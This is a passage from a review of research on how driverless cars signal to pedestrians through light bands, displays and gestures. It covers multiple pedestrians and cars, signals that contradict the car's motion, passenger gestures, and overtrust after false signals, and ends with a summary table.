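The scoping review covers 54 papers from 2014 to 2022 on signals in traffic with several people or vehicles. The most common concern, raised in 30 papers, was that people might not know whom a signal was for, but only 16 of the 54 reported experiments or observations of such traffic. Drivers have the same difficulty as pedestrians. In one experiment, a driverless car met a pedestrian and a human driver at once, and most participants mistakenly felt addressed when it gave way to the other person.

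Pedestrians also copy one another. In the study on public roads, most people in a group did not check the traffic if somebody was already on the crossing. One person's mistake about either kind of signal could therefore put others at risk.

A light signal can still help when other people are nearby. In *eHMI for All*, Colley and colleagues added standing pedestrians to some scenes and sent cyclists or pedestrians across the participant's path in others. The cyan light band still made participants feel safer and reduced their mental effort, with no sign that these distractions weakened either effect. But cars showed the band only when yielding to the participant, so participants could not mistakenly act on a signal meant for someone else.

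### Several cars

Wilbrink and Oehl tested a light with cars coming from both sides. In Braunschweig, Germany, 40 people aged 20 to 43 wore headsets and stood at the edge of a shared space. A driverless car led a short line of traffic from each direction at 20 km/h. Depending on the trial, both cars yielded, only one did, or neither did. The cars were shown with no signal, with a cyan band that pulsed for yielding, or with an augmented-reality display that drew the car's path and stopping point on the road, as if the pedestrian were wearing smart glasses. A fourth version combined the band and the display. The researchers explained and demonstrated every signal beforehand.

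| Signal, when both cars yielded | Time from start of scene to crossing | Feeling of safety, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.92 seconds | 4.40 |
| Light band | 12.69 seconds | 5.25 |
| Augmented reality | 11.46 seconds | 6.05 |
| Both | 11.48 seconds | 6.48 |

The light band saved people more than a second, but it made crossing less mentally demanding than having no signal only when both cars yielded. The augmented-reality display still helped when one car or neither yielded, possibly because it showed where each car would stop, whereas people using the band had to check both cars and combine the information themselves.

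Wilbrink and Oehl analysed crossing times only when both cars yielded, because otherwise people had to wait for traffic to pass. Their results therefore do not show how often a light on one car led someone to walk in front of the other. Their experiment also had no gesture condition.

Pedestrians who look back and forth can miss any signal that depends on movement. The scoping review describes a test-track study in which people missed light patterns on one driverless car because they were watching another. A brief nod would presumably be at least as easy to miss as a repeating pulse, while a still palm or a steady symbol would be visible whenever the pedestrian looked back.

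A signal that tells pedestrians to cross, such as a beckoning gesture, the word "Walk" or a projected zebra crossing, is particularly risky on a road with several lanes, because the next lane may not be clear. Adding more signals may not help. In an earlier study, participants disliked a combination of street lights, a printed hand on the car and a sound from a phone. They found it confusing and slow because they waited for all the signals to match.

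### When the signal contradicts the car's motion

A signal may indicate that a car is yielding when the car is not slowing down. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reports an online test of this with 149 people aged 19 to 71. Participants learned that a pulsing light band meant yielding, then watched videos of a small car and a bus, each with a band that was off, steady or pulsing. Each video stopped with the vehicle 11 metres away, and participants rated their willingness to cross on a scale from one to seven.

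| Vehicle | Light off | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, yielding | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Small car, not yielding | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus, yielding | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus, not yielding | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

The false signal made people almost as willing to cross in front of a car 1.3 seconds away at 30 km/h as in front of an unlit car that had slowed to 2 km/h. The signal also made them feel safer. For the small car, the paper's text describes the safety rating as lower with the false signal, but the averages beside it show a rise from 2.37 with no light to 3.58 with the signal.

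An average of 3.55 is still below the middle of the scale, and answers varied widely. Willingness to cross correlated strongly with how helpful people found the light (0.81) and weakly with how helpful they found the car's motion (0.24). Some participants seem to have believed the light while others ignored it. Speed is also harder to judge from a video than on a street. Lau, Jipp and Oehl contrast their result with a 2020 study by Dey and colleagues, in which people relied mainly on the car's motion when the light contradicted it.

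A car's motion can also mislead pedestrians, and an accurate light signal can then help. In the distance experiment, one car slowed from 50 to 20 km/h and then drove on. Without a signal, participants took the slowing as an offer to let them cross, and became less willing to cross only once they realised the car was not going to stop. When a steady light indicated that the car was not yielding, they were consistently less willing to cross during the last four seconds. Pedestrians who always trusted the motion over the signal would therefore also make mistakes.

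### A passenger in the driver's seat

A passenger in a driverless car may wave to a friend, stretch or swipe at an imaginary screen. In *User Gesticulation Inside an Automated Vehicle with External Communication can Cause Confusion*, Colley, Wankmüller and colleagues showed 59 people in the United States videos, filmed in Germany, of a car yielding. A person in the driver's or passenger's seat waved, made a stop gesture or did neither. A display on the grille read "Cross" or "Stopping", or was blank. The researchers told participants that the car drove itself and that passengers might be doing anything, and they explained the display before each video.

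| Person in the car | Would cross as the car approached | Would cross after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No gesture | 27.7% | 93.2% |
| Wave | 40.1% | 98.3% |
| Stop gesture | 22.0% | 76.8% |

Nearly a quarter of the answers were against crossing in front of a stationary car when the person inside seemed to be signalling stop. The gesture had a greater effect from the driver's seat than from the passenger's. Confusion was greatest when the person signalled stop while the display said "Cross". The message "Stopping" caused less conflict, probably because a car can stop while someone inside tells a pedestrian to wait.

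Participants relied less on the display when a person waved, even when the two signals agreed. When the display showed "Cross" and nobody gestured, participants rated their decision 6.08 on a scale from one (based on the person) to seven (based on the display). With a wave, the rating fell to 3.61, although participants had just read that the person was not driving.

The stop gesture only wasted time, because every car in the study yielded. A friendly wave from a passenger could be dangerous if the car were about to drive on, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also used words rather than lamps. A human gesture would probably compete with a light band in the same way, and might compete more with an animated hand, since pedestrians would see two hands and have to decide which one indicated what the car would do.

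### False signals after reliable ones

People may come to overtrust a signal after seeing it work many times. Kaleefathullah and colleagues studied this in Leeds with 60 people aged 18 to 35, in a room-sized simulator where they could walk across a virtual road. The main analysis excludes seven participants who repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding. A band of white light pulsed on most of the yielding cars, and the consent form explained what it meant.

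After 36 crossings, 18 of them with a light that correctly signalled yielding, the light band came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car continued at 48 km/h. About 35% of participants walked onto the road. The car needed less than three seconds to reach them, about as long as it takes to walk across the 4.2-metre lane. In ordinary encounters with non-yielding cars, which had no light, these participants almost never stepped out.

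One group had previously seen the light come on a second before braking began, and the other a second after. The researchers expected the early signal to cause more mistakes. The early signal made people cross sooner in front of yielding cars, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the signal failed. Delaying a signal until the car is braking may therefore not be enough to stop people relying on it. After the failure, participants trusted the car less and saw more risk.

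Pedestrians can quickly regain trust in a light signal after it has been wrong. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people in Germany, aged 18 to 80, cross a virtual road 12 times in front of a car that displayed a green person or a yellow hand. For nine of them, the display was wrong at the ninth crossing. Trust was high from the start, fell sharply after the error and soon recovered. Nobody was hit, but this is weak evidence of safety. The error alternated between participants, from a green person on a car that kept going to a yellow hand on one that stopped, so only four or five people faced the dangerous version. Even if each of them had a 35% chance of stepping out, the chance that none would do so would be between one in nine and one in six.

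Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that the same mistake can happen without a malfunction if the car is stopping for someone or something else.

### Whether human-like signals increase the risk

None of these experiments tested a false nod, wave or smile on a car that kept going. The yellow hand comes closest, but it is a familiar traffic symbol, and its false version was a signal to wait. This research therefore did not test whether people rely more on a human-like signal than on a light.

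Pedestrians may trust a gesture even when the car is not going to stop. In Beijing, one participant found a gesture reassuring without understanding it. In the American experiment with virtual drivers, nearly everyone preferred the driver who looked at them, even though the look did not mean that the car would stop. The Ulm participants took a passenger's wave into account even after reading that the car drove itself. However, people may trust a light more, because it can seem as official as a traffic signal, while they know from experience that human drivers make mistakes. A direct test would give two groups the same number of encounters in which the signal is correct, using a nod for one group and a pulsing light band for the other, and then show each group its signal on a car that does not slow down.

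Some breakdowns might be harmless because they would tend to make people wait. A waving hand that froze would look like a raised palm, and a pulsing band that stuck in its bright phase would look like the steady light that many designs use for automated driving. The greater danger is a working signal on a car that has made the wrong decision.

| Condition | Effect on gestures | Effect on lights | Strength of evidence |
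|---|---|---|---|
| Long distance | Fingers and small nods become hard to see | Visible if bright enough, but the pattern takes time to read | Calculation for gestures; one real-car test of lights, only within about 20 metres |
| Viewing from the side | Drawn hands narrow and may seem to face someone else | Small effect if the band surrounds the car | Observed with prototypes; comparison is reasoning |
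| Bright sun | Washes out drawn gestures; mechanical ones stay visible | Washes out weak lamps | Observed for lights; reasoning for gestures |
| Darkness | Hides mechanical gestures and body movements | Probably easier to see, apart from headlight glare | Reasoning only |
| Impaired sight | Shortens the reading distance | Red and green codes fail for some people | Reasoning only |
| Several pedestrians | Bystanders may act on a signal for someone else | Everyone receives the same message | Moderate for lights; indirect for gestures |
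| Several cars | A brief movement is easy to miss | Saves time, but reduces effort only when both cars yield | One headset experiment for lights; reasoning for gestures |
| Signal contradicts motion | Untested with a false yielding gesture | Many people believe the light | Moderate for lights, with one conflicting study |
| Passenger gestures | Two sets of gestures may compete | A human gesture may override the light | One online study, with text |
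| False signal after reliable ones | Untested | About 35% stepped out in one simulator study | Moderate for lights; none for gestures |
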